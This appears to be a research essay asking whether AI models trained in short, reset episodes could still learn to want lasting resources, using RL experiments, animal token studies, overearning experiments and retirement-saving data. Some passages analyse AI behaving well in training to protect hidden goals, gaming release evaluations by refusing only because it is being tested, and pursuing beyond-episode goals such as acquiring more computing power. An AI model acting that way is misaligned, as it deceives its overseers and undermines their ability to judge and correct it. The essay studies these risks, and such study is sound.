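Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a whole point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. Cooperation is therefore a simple form of saving, and it is the better choice if γ is above 1/2. The researchers set γ to 0, so each action got credit only for its immediate reward. Defecting always earns half a point more immediately, whatever the agent did last time, so the agent should learn to defect.

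Agents trained by a simple policy-gradient method learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals, it replaced the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth, judged by reward on the last step of the interval, and randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, although γ was still 0.

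Part of the explanation is that the outer loop takes later rewards into account. An agent that starts to defect gains half a point once, but if it keeps defecting it soon gets −1/2 per step, while agents that cooperate steadily get 0. Selection after the loss has arrived therefore favours cooperators. This can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step. The researchers suggest that selection also favours cooperators because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it tends to be in the better row of the table. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that rewarded only the total over the interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step, which fits this explanation.

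This kind of correlation can have an effect even without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns. With γ at 0, a Q-learning agent in the dilemma should still defect, but in three of the five runs the researchers show, it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 1/2, which makes defecting look better. When it switches to defecting, it soon earns −1/2 repeatedly, and cooperating looks better again. The two estimates stay close together, and the agent keeps returning to cooperation.

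The Q-learning result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, only 10 agents mostly cooperated, even though the researchers gave every agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The policy in the main experiment also had only one adjustable number, which set the chance of defecting. Language models are currently trained mostly with policy gradients. Agents trained that way learned to defect in this game when there was no outer loop, so the population-based result seems more relevant to language-model training than the Q-learning one.

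### Giving the investment to another learner

Krueger and colleagues also tried to remove the incentive. Their method, context swapping, moves the learners among several copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates, the benefit arrives after it has moved on and goes to the next learner in that copy. Unlike a reset, which destroys an investment, context swapping passes it intact to a competitor, so a learner that invests falls behind in the outer loop's comparison.

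In the dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and none of the Q-learning agents went on to cooperate most of the time. The exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation, in which a program recommended news articles to 10 types of user. Each recommendation increased users' interest in similar articles and affected how often they came back. The program could become more accurate either by predicting its users better or by changing them. Changed users are rather like a stock, because they keep making later predictions easier. Population-based training made the programs accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further, and context swapping had no significant effect on this shift. The researchers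 think context swapping was unsuited to this simulation because the copies of the environment diverged, so the best recommendations for one copy's users were not the best for another's, whereas in the dilemma every copy offered the same choice.

### Outer loops in AI development

AI companies already have a kind of outer loop, because they test models, decide which to release and change their training in response to what they find. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this as a selection process on top of reinforcement learning. This process can favour behaviour that reinforcement learning penalises. Suppose developers test a model by offering it high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about its reward will do it, and the developers may then decide not to release it, whereas a model that wants to be released will refuse and give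 up the reward.

This outer loop is probably much weaker than the one in the dilemma. The agents there learned to cooperate when the population was large and selection was frequent, whereas a company occasionally chooses among a few candidates. Choosing the best of eight models conveys at most three bits of information, or three yes-or-no answers, while ordinary training makes many thousands of updates. Carlsmith also expects outer loops to exert less pressure than direct training in many cases. But developers who dislike a model's behaviour can also change the rewards and train it again, and the new rewards then influence every update.

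What this outer loop rewards also depends on what survives from one episode to the next. In the dilemma, the agent's last action affected its next reward, so it could benefit from planning ahead. If each coding task starts on a fresh machine, files and money from earlier tasks can't help a model do well in the final evaluation, however many episodes the outer loop covers. The developers' opinion of the model does survive, so this kind of selection gives a model more reason to care about its reputation with them than about money, at least until they decide whether to release it.

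Some writers think it could also favour longer-term goals. In a 2026 post on whether AI systems will seek reward beyond the current episode, Anders and Alex consider it moderately likely that some models will do so and will behave well in training to protect that goal. They expect developers' choices to favour these models. Redwood Research describes a possible model with shorter-term goals, which wants influence over what the AI does once released. It would generally care about influence only during the period in which selection takes place, such as up to and during its release, rather than over decades. That period is far longer than a coding task but much shorter than the time over which a person can benefit from a good reputation.

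## How do money and rank come to be wanted within one life?

Step 1 of the objection is that people come to want wealth and rank for their own sake because these keep bringing benefits throughout one continuing life. This is right only if the length of a life helps people learn these desires. If people learn to want money from rewards that arrive within minutes or days, an AI system might learn the same thing in an episode of that length. And if the desire for rank is innate, people don't learn it from rewards within their own lives.

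### How a token becomes worth working for

A hungry animal has no interest in a plastic token at first, but it will learn to work for tokens if it can exchange them for food. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. A neutral thing comes to reinforce behaviour because it predicts something that already does, such as food.

A token that buys only food loses much of its appeal when the animal is full. If it also buys water, warmth and company, the animal almost always has a use for it. Money is the standard human example. Someone who has wanted money when hungry, cold, lonely and bored may end up wanting it nearly all the time, with no particular purchase in mind. This doesn't yet pass the test for an intrinsic desire, because the money still buys things, though it looks a lot like one.

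Burk, Taswell and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Motivation to Earn Symbolic Reinforcers*, studied five monkeys whose token totals repeatedly returned to zero. On each trial, a monkey saw two of four pictures, worth +2, +1, −1 and −2 tokens, and chose one by looking at it. The chosen picture changed the monkey's total by its value three times out of four and otherwise had no effect. The tokens appeared as circles on the screen. Every four to six trials they disappeared one by one, each with a drop of juice, and the monkey started again with none. It could not choose when to cash them in. New pictures replaced the old ones every 108 trials, but a token was always worth one drop. With about nine of these 108-trial blocks per session and 20 sessions per monkey, the data include almost 4,000 cash-outs for each animal.

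The researchers modelled how much juice a monkey could expect from each state it might be in. A state combined the number of tokens, the number of trials since the last juice, the stage of the current trial and how often the monkey had seen this pair of pictures. Its value was

V(s) = the highest expected value, over the available actions, of r + γV(s′)

where r is the juice received now and s′ is the next state. Since r is zero except at a cash-out, every other state gets its value from what comes after it. Tokens raise the value because they predict juice, and a good picture raises it because it predicts tokens.

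The calculation continues past the cash-out by adding the value of the next state, in which the monkey has no tokens but can earn more. Bootstrapping can carry value past a timeout in much the same way. In the examples given for one monkey, values ranged from about 11 to 20 drops of juice. Perfect choices would earn only about 4.4 tokens per cycle on average, so even the lowest value includes juice from later cycles.

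The monkeys were keener to work when these values were higher. All five began trials sooner, and they tended to choose faster and abandon fewer trials. The number of tokens mattered most for how soon they began and how often they gave up. They were slow to begin just after a cash-out, when they had no tokens. Burk and colleagues argue that if juice alone were reinforcing the work, the monkeys should have been quickest then, so the tokens must have become motivating too. That seems right, though the monkeys may also have been a little less thirsty just after a cash-out.

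The researchers tried discount factors (γ) from 0.8 to 0.999 per step of the model, and 0.999 fitted best for every monkey, but only slightly. In a cycle of five trials, the juice comes 19 steps after the start, so at the start a drop keeps 98% of its value with a γ of 0.999 and about 1.4% with a γ of 0.8. Extra tokens raise the value of a state in both cases. We therefore can't tell from the monkeys' behaviour whether juice from later cycles influenced them, and an animal that barely looked beyond the next cash-out might have behaved in much the same way.

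So tokens can motivate an animal within cycles that probably last less than a minute and end in a reset. But the monkey received a reward for every token at the reset, so the closer comparison is with coins that an agent can spend before its game ends.

The experiment doesn't show that the monkeys wanted tokens for their own sake, because the tokens never stopped leading to juice. The one small hint that they did is that they abandoned more trials when both pictures could lose them tokens. An abandoned trial started again, so giving up only delayed the juice, and giving up would never happen in the model. Perhaps the monkeys disliked the prospect of a loss in itself, but that wouldn't necessarily mean they wanted tokens for their own sake.

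### How far ahead the brain's learning signal reaches

Much of what researchers know about this signal comes from dopamine neurons, which fire more when things turn out better than expected. On the standard account, their activity tracks the difference between r + γV(s′) and the earlier prediction V(s), and the brain uses this difference to correct the prediction. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that the wiring of the dopamine system performs this calculation, with a γ below 1. It also notes that researchers still dispute whether animals learn this way.

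Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, measured how steeply individual neurons discount delayed rewards. Mice learned that each of four smells meant water after a delay of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the smell with the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew. Across 50 neurons, the average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At that average, water ten seconds away counts for about 0.3% of its full value. The researchers recorded 43 neurons in both this task and a second one, in which the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. Neurons with a longer horizon in one task tended to have a longer one in the other.

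Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, review evidence that animals discount steeply at first and then more slowly. A single γ would give a constant rate, so the mixture may explain this pattern, because averaging several constant rates produces it. If one neuron has a γ of 0.5 per second and another has 0.9, the first second of delay removes 30% of the average value. The eleventh removes only about 10% of what is left, because by then nearly all the remaining value comes from the neuron with the higher γ. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already built a model that worked this way.

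These results don't rule out much longer horizons, because the longest delay in the mouse experiment was under ten seconds. A neuron that discounted over hours would have looked as if it didn't discount at all. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that the horizon in rats differs between parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine. But a pension is decades away, and no plausible adjustment to these numbers would extend the horizon that far. With a γ of 0.999 per second, a reward an hour away is worth less than 3% of an immediate one, and a reward a day away is worth practically nothing.

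Value can pass back from a pension to a savings account to a monthly payslip, just as it passes from juice to tokens to pictures. This explains how a payslip can become rewarding, but adding links doesn't lengthen the horizon, because the value still shrinks with every second between the payslip and the pension. The brain might count events instead of seconds, as the monkey model does, so that a quiet month uses up only a few steps. Or people might think about old age and feel pleased or frightened now by what they imagine. Such planning gives them an instrumental reason to save without making money rewarding in itself.

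The simplest explanation is that each step in the chain brings its own rewards. People spend part of their wages within days, and admiration comes within seconds of whatever earned it. A comfortable retirement comes only once, too late to reinforce much saving. If this is how people learn to want money, they learn it over many short cycles of earning and spending, and someone who has never had savings could learn it as well as anyone.

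The objector can answer that a continuing life still matters because money stays useful throughout it. A child who learns that coins buy sweets will find by forty that they buy nearly everything, and will have seen this confirmed thousands of times, for many different needs, whereas an agent's coins work only in one game. This difference is real, but it concerns how widely and reliably a resource is useful and has little to do with the horizon. Developers could reduce it while keeping every reset, by training an agent on many tasks in which the same resource helps.

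On this account, an AI may even learn over longer horizons than a person does. Language-model training usually doesn't discount later rewards, so an action can get credit for a reward that arrives hours later, far beyond any delay in the mouse experiment. Step 1 is right that people learn to want money within one life, but the decades they live seem to contribute less to that learning than it implies.

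### The case for an innate desire for rank

Most birds in the crow family hide food, which helps them through periods of scarcity. A meal that comes weeks later probably couldn't teach a bird to do this. More likely, evolution has made hiding food attractive in itself. The desire for rank could have a similar origin, but the desire for money can't have evolved directly, because coins are less than 3,000 years old.

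Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, make the main case that the desire for rank is fundamental. By status they mean the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person gets from others, as distinct from wealth or the power to coerce. They call a motive fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, it drives many kinds of behaviour, it doesn't derive from another motive, and it appears across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. They conclude that the desire for status meets all four conditions.

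Some of the review's evidence is strong. In one set of studies, people with higher status among their friends, colleagues or neighbours were happier. Another study followed business students into their first jobs and found that their well-being rose or fell with their status. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, those who felt respected tended to report greater well-being in every region. The review also suggests that money appeals to people partly because it brings rank. National studies find only a weak link between income and happiness, but people who earn more than their neighbours tend to be more satisfied. If so, the desire for money, which people have to learn, may get some of its strength from an older desire for rank.

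But evidence that a motive is fundamental is not evidence that it is innate. Anderson and colleagues argue that high status helped people to survive and reproduce throughout human evolution. They also say that present-day conditions would probably produce the motive anyway, because people with high status get more attention, influence and access to scarce resources in every society. Someone who grew up in any of the 123 countries could have learned from experience that being respected brings benefits. To test whether the motive derives from another, Anderson and colleagues mostly checked whether status still matters after allowing for the need to belong, the rival explanation proposed by other psychologists. This leaves open whether people would still want status if it brought them nothing else. Several well-known lists of basic human motives don't include status.

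An innate desire for rank is still plausible, since animals in many social species compete for it. I don't know how much of the desire is innate and how much is learned, but a mixture seems more likely than either extreme. People may be born liking respect and then learn what earns it.

### What passes from one life to the next

If the desire for rank is innate, evolution was the training process, each human life is an episode, and death is the reset. Genes carry over between lives, as an agent's weights do between episodes, and those that helped their carriers leave more descendants became more common. Evolution would then already have produced a strong intrinsic desire through episodes that all end, which is unlikely according to step 4 of the objection. Each episode only had to be long enough for rank to help a person leave more descendants, and a human life is easily long enough.

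The reset is also incomplete, because children inherit. Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, measured how much in 21 populations of hunter-gatherers, gardeners, herders and farmers. They define wealth broadly. Material wealth includes land, animals and household goods, relational wealth consists of social ties such as partners in sharing food, and embodied wealth includes strength, skill and body weight. Their model is

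child's expected wealth = β × parents' wealth + (1 − β) × average wealth

with all wealth in logarithms. If β is 0, every child can expect the average, whatever the parents had. The closer β is to 1, the more of the parents' advantage or disadvantage survives. The last column of the table works out what each β means for a child whose parents have twice the average.

| Kind of wealth | β | Child's expected lead over the average |
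|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 0.66 | 58% |
| Farm land | 0.45 | 37% |
| All material wealth | 0.37 | 29% |
| Relational wealth | 0.19 | 14% |
| Embodied wealth | 0.12 | 9% |

Of the kinds of wealth in the table, livestock passes most fully from parent to child. *Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia* explains that animals last, are easy to hand over and multiply, so a family with a large herd can pull further ahead. Social ties are the closest thing in the table to rank, and most of a parent's advantage in them is gone after one generation.

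How much wealth a family keeps across generations therefore depends on how it makes a living. Among herders, the average β, weighted by the importance of each kind of wealth, is 0.43, and a child from the richest tenth is more than 20 times as likely as one from the poorest tenth to end up in the richest tenth. Among hunter-gatherers, the average is 0.19, and a child from the richest tenth is a little over three times as likely to end up there. For modern societies, *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* gives correlations of 0.15 to 0.65 between parents' and children's incomes, though some scholars think wealth lasts longer across generations than these figures suggest.

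The hunter-gatherer figures matter most because people lived by foraging for most of the time in which an innate desire for rank could have evolved. But they are also among the least reliable. They come from five recent populations, two of them settled fishers who also farm, and they rely on anthropologists' judgements of how important each kind of wealth was in the populations they studied. β measures only how closely children resemble their parents, whatever the cause. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that people evolved to want rank mainly because of what it brought within a lifetime, including more surviving children. The β for the number of children who survived to age five averages 0.09 across the populations with data, so parents hardly passed on even that success.

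If a training run corresponds to evolution and an episode to a life, an agent whose files vanish at every reset has a β of 0 for files, and hunter-gatherers were not so far above that. The two cases differ in what happens during the life or episode. A forager spent decades among the same few people, whose respect brought food, allies and mates. A coding agent usually works alone on a bug, and nobody's respect can help it before the reset. An agent that worked for a long time alongside others, and needed their cooperation, would have more to gain from rank, even if everyone forgot its rank afterwards.

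Evolution might also have needed intrinsic desires more than AI training does. Genes can't contain an up-to-date plan for getting ahead in a particular village, so a general liking for respect may have been the best that selection could produce. A model that can work out what each task requires has less need for such a liking. But Kokotajlo's proposed mechanism would make intrinsic desires more likely, because if working this out every time takes a lot of computation, training may replace the reasoning with the desire.

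## Do people stop accumulating when saving can no longer pay?

If people want money only because it keeps benefiting them, they should lose interest in it once it can't. We can therefore test step 1 of the objection on adults by finding situations in which a surplus brings its owner little or nothing and seeing whether people still build one.

### Chocolates that nobody could take home

In *Overearning* (2013), Christopher Hsee, Jiao Zhang and colleagues gave people something very like an episode. Bownds (2013), in a blog post with the same title, quotes their description of it as a miniature life with a fixed span. Each participant sat alone at a computer for two five-minute phases. In the first phase, they could listen to pleasant piano music or press a key to interrupt it with a short, ugly noise like someone sawing wood. A certain number of presses earned a chocolate, and the computer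 showed the running total. In the second phase, they could eat the chocolates but not earn more, and had to leave any uneaten ones behind. The researchers explained all of this in advance and told participants that their only aim was to be as happy as possible.

The best plan is to decide how many chocolates one will want, earn that many and then enjoy the music. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that a separate group of people, after hearing the procedure described, said they would need about four chocolates to feel satisfied.

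Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) gives results for two groups that earned at different rates. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

| | High earners | Low earners |
|---|---|---|
| Presses needed for one chocolate | 20 | 120 |
| Average number of chocolates earned | 10.7 | 2.5 |
| Presses this took | about 214 | about 300 |
| Presses needed for four chocolates | 80 | 480 |

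The high earners ate only 4.3 of their chocolates, so they wasted about 60% of what they had earned. The low earners did not show this pattern, but they had little chance to, because they earned fewer than four chocolates on average.

Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", meaning that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough. Their main evidence is that the two groups did about the same amount of work, although the averages imply that the low earners pressed the key about 40% more often. But if both groups had been aiming for four chocolates, the low earners would have had to press six times as often.

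Similar effort doesn't rule out a desire for the chocolates themselves, though. Suppose a person's satisfaction depends on the size of the pile, whether or not they will eat it, and that it rises by the same amount each time the pile doubles. If they press p times and each chocolate takes k presses, they have p/k chocolates. With a and w as constants for how much they like chocolates and how much they dislike the noise, their overall satisfaction is

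a ln(p/k) − wp

This is highest at p = a/w, whatever k is. So a person who wanted a bigger pile for its own sake, but valued each extra chocolate a little less than the last, would work equally hard at both rates, as would a person who pressed until they were tired.

The other experiments separate the two explanations better. In one, the rewards were jokes on a screen, and participants had to get through all the jokes they had earned in three minutes. Anyone who earned too many saw them go by too fast to read, so a surplus did harm. The best number averaged 6.6. Participants who started work straight away earned 11.3, while those asked to think first about how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end. People who really wanted a large stock of jokes should still want it after a moment's thought, but a habit of pressing the key might not persist. Participants who had named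 a number may have felt they ought to stick to it, but the number they reached was close to the best one.

In another experiment, participants needed only 10 key presses to earn a chocolate. When they reached 12 chocolates, the computer told some that they could earn no more and told the rest that they could carry on. Those who were told to stop earning could still press the key, but they worked less, listened to more music and rated themselves as happier than the others did. So people weren't pressing because they enjoyed it or had nothing better to do. The result is also evidence against a strong desire for more chocolates, since someone with that desire should mind being stopped. However, 12 was already about three times as many as most people would eat, so the limit only kept them from earning chocolates they had no use for.

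The behaviour analyst Andy Lattal, writing in Aubrey Daniels International's *Overearning?*, objects that the researchers never worked out what was reinforcing the behaviour. If people do more of something than expected, Lattal argues, some part of the process must be rewarding them, possibly the accumulation itself. On this view, calling the behaviour mindless only names what the experimenters failed to explain. Lattal thinks the study showed only that college students earned more chocolates than they ate.

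This criticism is useful here because it would make the experiment more relevant to intrinsic desire. The computer kept a running total, and a number that goes up may have become rewarding in the same way as the monkeys' tokens, after years in which bigger numbers in games, exams and bank accounts had meant something good. The experiment with the limit fits this too, because pressing the key no longer raised the total once a participant had 12 chocolates. Hiding the total from half of the participants would be a simple way to find out. (Lattal also says that the students themselves had estimated, before they started, that they could eat just under four. If so, they overearned despite having thought about it, which is hard to square with the effect of forethought in the joke experiment.)

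No independent replication of these experiments seems to have been published, and Hsee says the results may not carry over to ordinary work. A more basic limit on what they can tell us about resets is that participants were used to keeping leftover chocolates or giving them to friends, and faced the rule against taking any home only once, for ten minutes. The experiments show that people who have already learned to accumulate don't stop as soon as it becomes pointless, but not whether they would have learned to accumulate if they had never been able to keep a surplus or give it away.

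### Spending down in old age

Old age is a much longer test, with real money. In economists' simplest model of lifetime saving, people build up wealth while they work, start spending it when they retire and die with nothing, much like the ideal planner who runs down a stock before a known end.

Retired Americans, especially richer ones, don't stop accumulating when saving can no longer pay. *Why Do Retired Households Draw Down Their Wealth So Slowly?* (French, Jones and McGee, 2023) describes households aged 71 to 76 in 1996 that a national survey followed until 2014. Among people living alone, the typical member of the top third by income started with about $200,000 (in 2014 dollars), and those who survived still held substantial wealth well into their nineties. The middle third spent some of their savings, and the bottom third had almost nothing to spend. Couples in the top third started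 with around $300,000. While both partners were alive, couples ran down their wealth at least as slowly as single people did. *Why Do Couples and Singles Save During Retirement?* (De Nardi, French and colleagues) finds that retired couples' savings actually tend to rise with age. About 40% of households leave nothing when their last member dies, but the other estates average $335,000.

The figures slightly understate how fast people spend their savings, because poorer people die sooner and richer people make up a growing share of the survivors. French and colleagues say the puzzle remains no matter how researchers correct for this.

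These people may not want wealth for its own sake, because money can still be useful in retirement for two reasons. The first is that people don't know when they will die, which makes them more like the agents that couldn't see the clock than the chocolate earners. VoxEU's *Savings after retirement* estimates that a healthy, high-income woman of 70 has a 14% chance of living to 95. An unhealthy man of 70 in the bottom fifth by income can expect to live only six more years, compared with 16 for a healthy woman in the top fifth, so it makes sense for richer people to spend more slowly.

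The second reason is the cost of care. For single people with middling incomes, average medical spending, including what the public programme Medicaid pays, rises from about $6,000 a year at age 76 to $26,000 at 100. In any year, 5% of retired people account for almost half of all retired people's out-of-pocket medical spending. A 90-year-old with $200,000 in the bank may therefore be keeping it to pay for a nursing home, rather than for the sake of having money.

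De Nardi, French and Jones showed in 2010 that these two risks alone could account for how much wealth typical single retirees hold at different ages, in a model where nobody cares about leaving an inheritance. When they added a desire to leave one, the estimated desire was strong, especially among the richest, and the model fitted the data about equally well. French and colleagues regard telling these motives apart as the central difficulty of the field. The same savings can pay for a nursing home or go to a daughter, and retirees don't have to decide which until late in life.

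Other evidence partly separates the motives for keeping wealth. When one member of a couple dies, 31% of couples pass some wealth to people other than the surviving partner, and those couples pass on an average of $248,000. This is almost certainly deliberate, since the partner could have had the money. Yet most studies find that retired people with children spend their savings about as fast as those without. In one survey, people divided an imaginary prize between a fund for their heirs and a fund for their own care, and care mattered at least as much to many older people. Homeownership explains some of the wealth that these motives don't. Retired Americans have an average of 46% of their wealth in their homes, and many don't want to move. In 2011, only about 2% of older homeowners had the kind of loan that lets them spend the value of a house while living in it.

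French and colleagues review three leading explanations, precaution, inheritance and housing, and habit isn't among them. That isn't strong evidence against habit. If models with and without a desire to leave an inheritance fit the figures about equally well, a model with a simple liking for being rich might fit them too, and it would also predict that childless people hold on to their money. Such a liking could also help explain why so few people buy annuities, which exchange a lump sum for an income that lasts as long as the buyer lives. Someone who feared only running out of money should want one, but someone who liked having the money would dislike giving up the lump sum. But there are more ordinary reasons to avoid annuities. They tie up money that a person may suddenly need for medical bills, they leave less for heirs, and many people underestimate how long they will live.

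In the 1970s, an error in the US Social Security formula created something close to an experiment. It gave people born between 1911 and 1916 higher benefits than people born just before or after, and those who got the higher benefits left significantly larger inheritances. The economists who studied this took it as evidence that people want to leave money to others, but the same thing would have happened if the recipients had kept their spending the same and let the extra money build up.

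Retired people in Sweden and the United States draw down their wealth at different speeds, and differences in public health insurance explain about a third of that gap. This is the best evidence that retirement saving depends at least partly on its usefulness. Nobody has shown that people do the rest of the saving for its own sake, and very little retirement saving happens after it has stopped being useful.

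### When other people take the surplus

In some foraging societies, people live as long as people elsewhere, but anyone who builds up a surplus gains little from it because others claim it.

The anthropologist James Woodburn distinguished immediate-return societies from delayed-return ones. According to the extracts from his work in P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies*, people in immediate-return societies hunt or gather food and eat it that day or over the next few days, without storing it. Their tools are simple and easy to replace. In delayed-return societies, which include all farmers who work for themselves, people put labour into boats, stores, fields or herds that bring returns months or years later, and they depend on others to respect their claim to those returns.

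The Hadza of northern Tanzania, one of Woodburn's examples, live in camps of about 30 people and move every four to six weeks. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) explains that people in a camp divide food almost evenly, and that anyone with two knives can expect someone with fewer to demand one. It compares this arrangement to a tax of nearly 100%. In the build-or-work model, such a tax would have much the same effect as an episode of one step, since the builder would give up reward now and someone else would get the benefit.

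Woodburn's account suggests that the Hadza accumulate little even though some of them want more. A society would hardly need so much enforcement against accumulation if nobody were inclined to get ahead. People who carry everything they own have a practical reason to own little, but the Hadza sanctions extend to things that weigh almost nothing, such as beads, arrowheads and arrow poison. The Hadza know how to dry and store meat, but a successful hunter isn't allowed to use a kill to build wealth or prestige. Men in large camps spend more time gambling with one another than getting food, which keeps their metal-tipped arrows, knives and axes changing hands. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, people also scorn a hunter who boasts.

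In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) gave 117 Hadza adults either more or fewer banana chips than an unnamed person in the same camp, and let them give some away or take some in private. Eurasia Review's *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers* reports that of those who started with more, 40.9% gave some away and 30% took even more. Of those who started with less, 58.8% took from the other person, often going beyond an equal split. The most common choice overall was to take everything. So the even division of food in camp seems to depend heavily on people asking for their share. But the experiment used food, and wanting more to eat is different from wanting to have more than one can use.

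### An attachment to what one owns

Apicella and colleagues tested for the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. This is closer to valuing a possession for its own sake. In the classic experiment, the researcher gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About 90% in each group kept what they had, while people who simply chose between the two picked each about half the time.

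Tourism had divided the Hadza into two groups. In camps near the village of Mangola, close to the safari parks, some people met tourists almost every day in the high season, sold them bows and arrows, and bought food and other goods in the village. Tourists rarely reached the camps farther away, because finding them could take days of off-road driving. In 2010, Apicella and colleagues gave 91 adults from eight camps a packet of biscuits and offered to swap it for another flavour, then did the same with lighters of two colours. Because each person's first item was chosen at random, someone with no attachment to it should swap about half the time.

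People in the isolated camps swapped 53% of the time (with a statistical uncertainty range of 43% to 64%), compared with 25% of the time near Mangola (16% to 34%).

The researchers considered several other explanations. People who were more attached to their possessions might have moved to the tourist area, but for this to explain the result, nearly all of them would have had to move. In a comparison of camps on opposite sides of the lake, only 3.8% of social ties crossed between the two areas. People near Mangola might also have been more familiar with the goods, but the village didn't sell these biscuits or lighters, and among the isolated camps, distance to the village made no difference.

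The evidence is still weaker than 91 people and 182 choices suggest, because everyone in a camp shares the same circumstances and there were only eight camps. In the stricter version of the experiment, the researcher tossed a coin in front of the participant and handed nothing over until the participant had chosen. People then swapped 44% of the time in the isolated camps and 23% near Mangola, a gap that was only marginally significant. The *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2013) traces the difference between the two versions to lighters, which people in the isolated camps swapped 62% of the time when they were already holding one but 31% of the time after the coin toss, about the same rate as people near Mangola. Only 16 people in the isolated camps chose whether to swap a lighter after the coin toss, and Apicella and colleagues reasonably attribute the low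 rate to chance.

Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear, because people near Mangola had met trade, wages, private ownership, new goods and foreigners all at once. Keeping a packet of biscuits also shows only a small preference for one's own thing over an almost identical one, not a desire to be rich. But that preference does pass part of the test for intrinsic value, since a blue lighter and a red one make fire equally well.

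The appendix has photographs of something more like accumulation, in which men near Mangola make or sit beside large numbers of arrows. A hunter can reuse an arrow several times, so a large stock doesn't help with hunting. The men were making the arrows to sell. The same people, with the same upbringing, built up stocks where doing so had become profitable. This accumulation was instrumental, and it developed quickly, since only about one car of tourists a week visited the area in the high season of 1995, compared with 10 to 20 in 2010.

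Evidence from other apes weakly supports the same conclusion. Apicella and colleagues cite an experiment in which chimpanzees were reluctant to give up tools they could use at once to get food, but not tools with no immediate use. But young American children already show the endowment effect, so if people learn it from markets and private property, they can learn it early.

### Gaining the desire and keeping it

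Whether people need lasting gains to acquire a desire for wealth is a separate question from whether they need them to keep it.

The Hadza are the most relevant case for how people acquire the desire to accumulate, and they give the objection qualified support. People in the isolated camps live continuous lives and remember the previous year, yet they showed no extra attachment to their own things. A long life doesn't seem to be enough if possessions bring little benefit to their owner. People near Mangola did benefit privately from their possessions, but not necessarily after a long wait. Tourists arrived almost daily, so a man could sell an arrow soon after making it. Together with the monkeys, whose tokens became motivating although their totals kept returning to zero, this suggests that a stock has to reward its owner repeatedly for a desire to form, but doesn't have to last for decades.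 An episode could meet that condition if it allowed enough time to earn and spend, but not if every gain disappeared unused.

The chocolate experiments show that people can go on accumulating for several minutes after a surplus has become worthless, even when they know the rules. For most of them this may have been habit, since asking people to think first almost removed the surplus in the joke experiment. Such a habit can continue for a while without lasting gains, but it might not survive many disappointments. Retired people accumulate for far longer, but they have so many good reasons to save that we can't tell how much they would accumulate without them.

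A better test would put the same people through the chocolate experiment 50 times. If they ended up stopping at four chocolates, lasting gains would be necessary for the behaviour to continue. If they still earned ten when they could say exactly how many they would eat, that would be much better evidence of an intrinsic desire to accumulate. An agent that learns to want coins in training is more like these people than like someone who does the experiment once, because it goes through the reset repeatedly while it is still learning.

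## Can a model trained in short episodes still come to want lasting resources?

Short episodes may give a model no reward for saving, but the model could still learn a goal that differs from the reward. Training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded actions, and several goals could have led to them. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins. The model might come to want coins in the current episode, or as many coins as possible over all time. If it doesn't know that other episodes exist, or rarely has a chance to give up coins now for more later, both goals lead to the same actions and so earn the same reward.

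A reset makes it harder for training to separate wanting coins within an episode from wanting them for ever. If nothing the model does can affect a later episode, even a model that wants coins for ever can do no better than collect them now. The reset therefore removes the reward for saving for later episodes, but it also removes most of the situations in which wanting to save would reduce the model's reward. An exception is a game that rewards only what the coins buy. A model that won't spend its last coins before the reset then gets less reward, and training should weaken its reluctance to spend.

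### Do goals last for ever by default?

A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the incentivized episode ends. Carlsmith describes two ways a model could come to have one. In the first, the goal arises independently of how the model thinks about training, and it survives because acting on it earns enough reward. A desire for coins over all time might survive this way.

The main argument for expecting this is that goals have no time limit unless something adds one. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem might naturally learn the goal of solving it, and still care about that after the five minutes are up. *Non-myopia stories* bases a similar argument on simplicity. In its example, a model earns reward each day for the stamps it collects that day. "Collect as many stamps as possible" is a simpler goal than the same goal with "until 11:59 tonight" added, and training may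 favour simpler goals.

Several goals fit the maths example. The model might want its own answer to be correct, and that goal is finished once it has answered. Similarly, Carlsmith points out that a model can care that its reply is honest without caring about anything the reply causes later, even though the goal mentions no deadline. The model might instead want somebody to solve the problem, in which case the goal outlasts the episode only if the model fails. Or it might want to solve as many problems as possible, and then it would always have a use for more computing power. So a goal without an end date creates a lasting desire for resources only if the model can never finish it.

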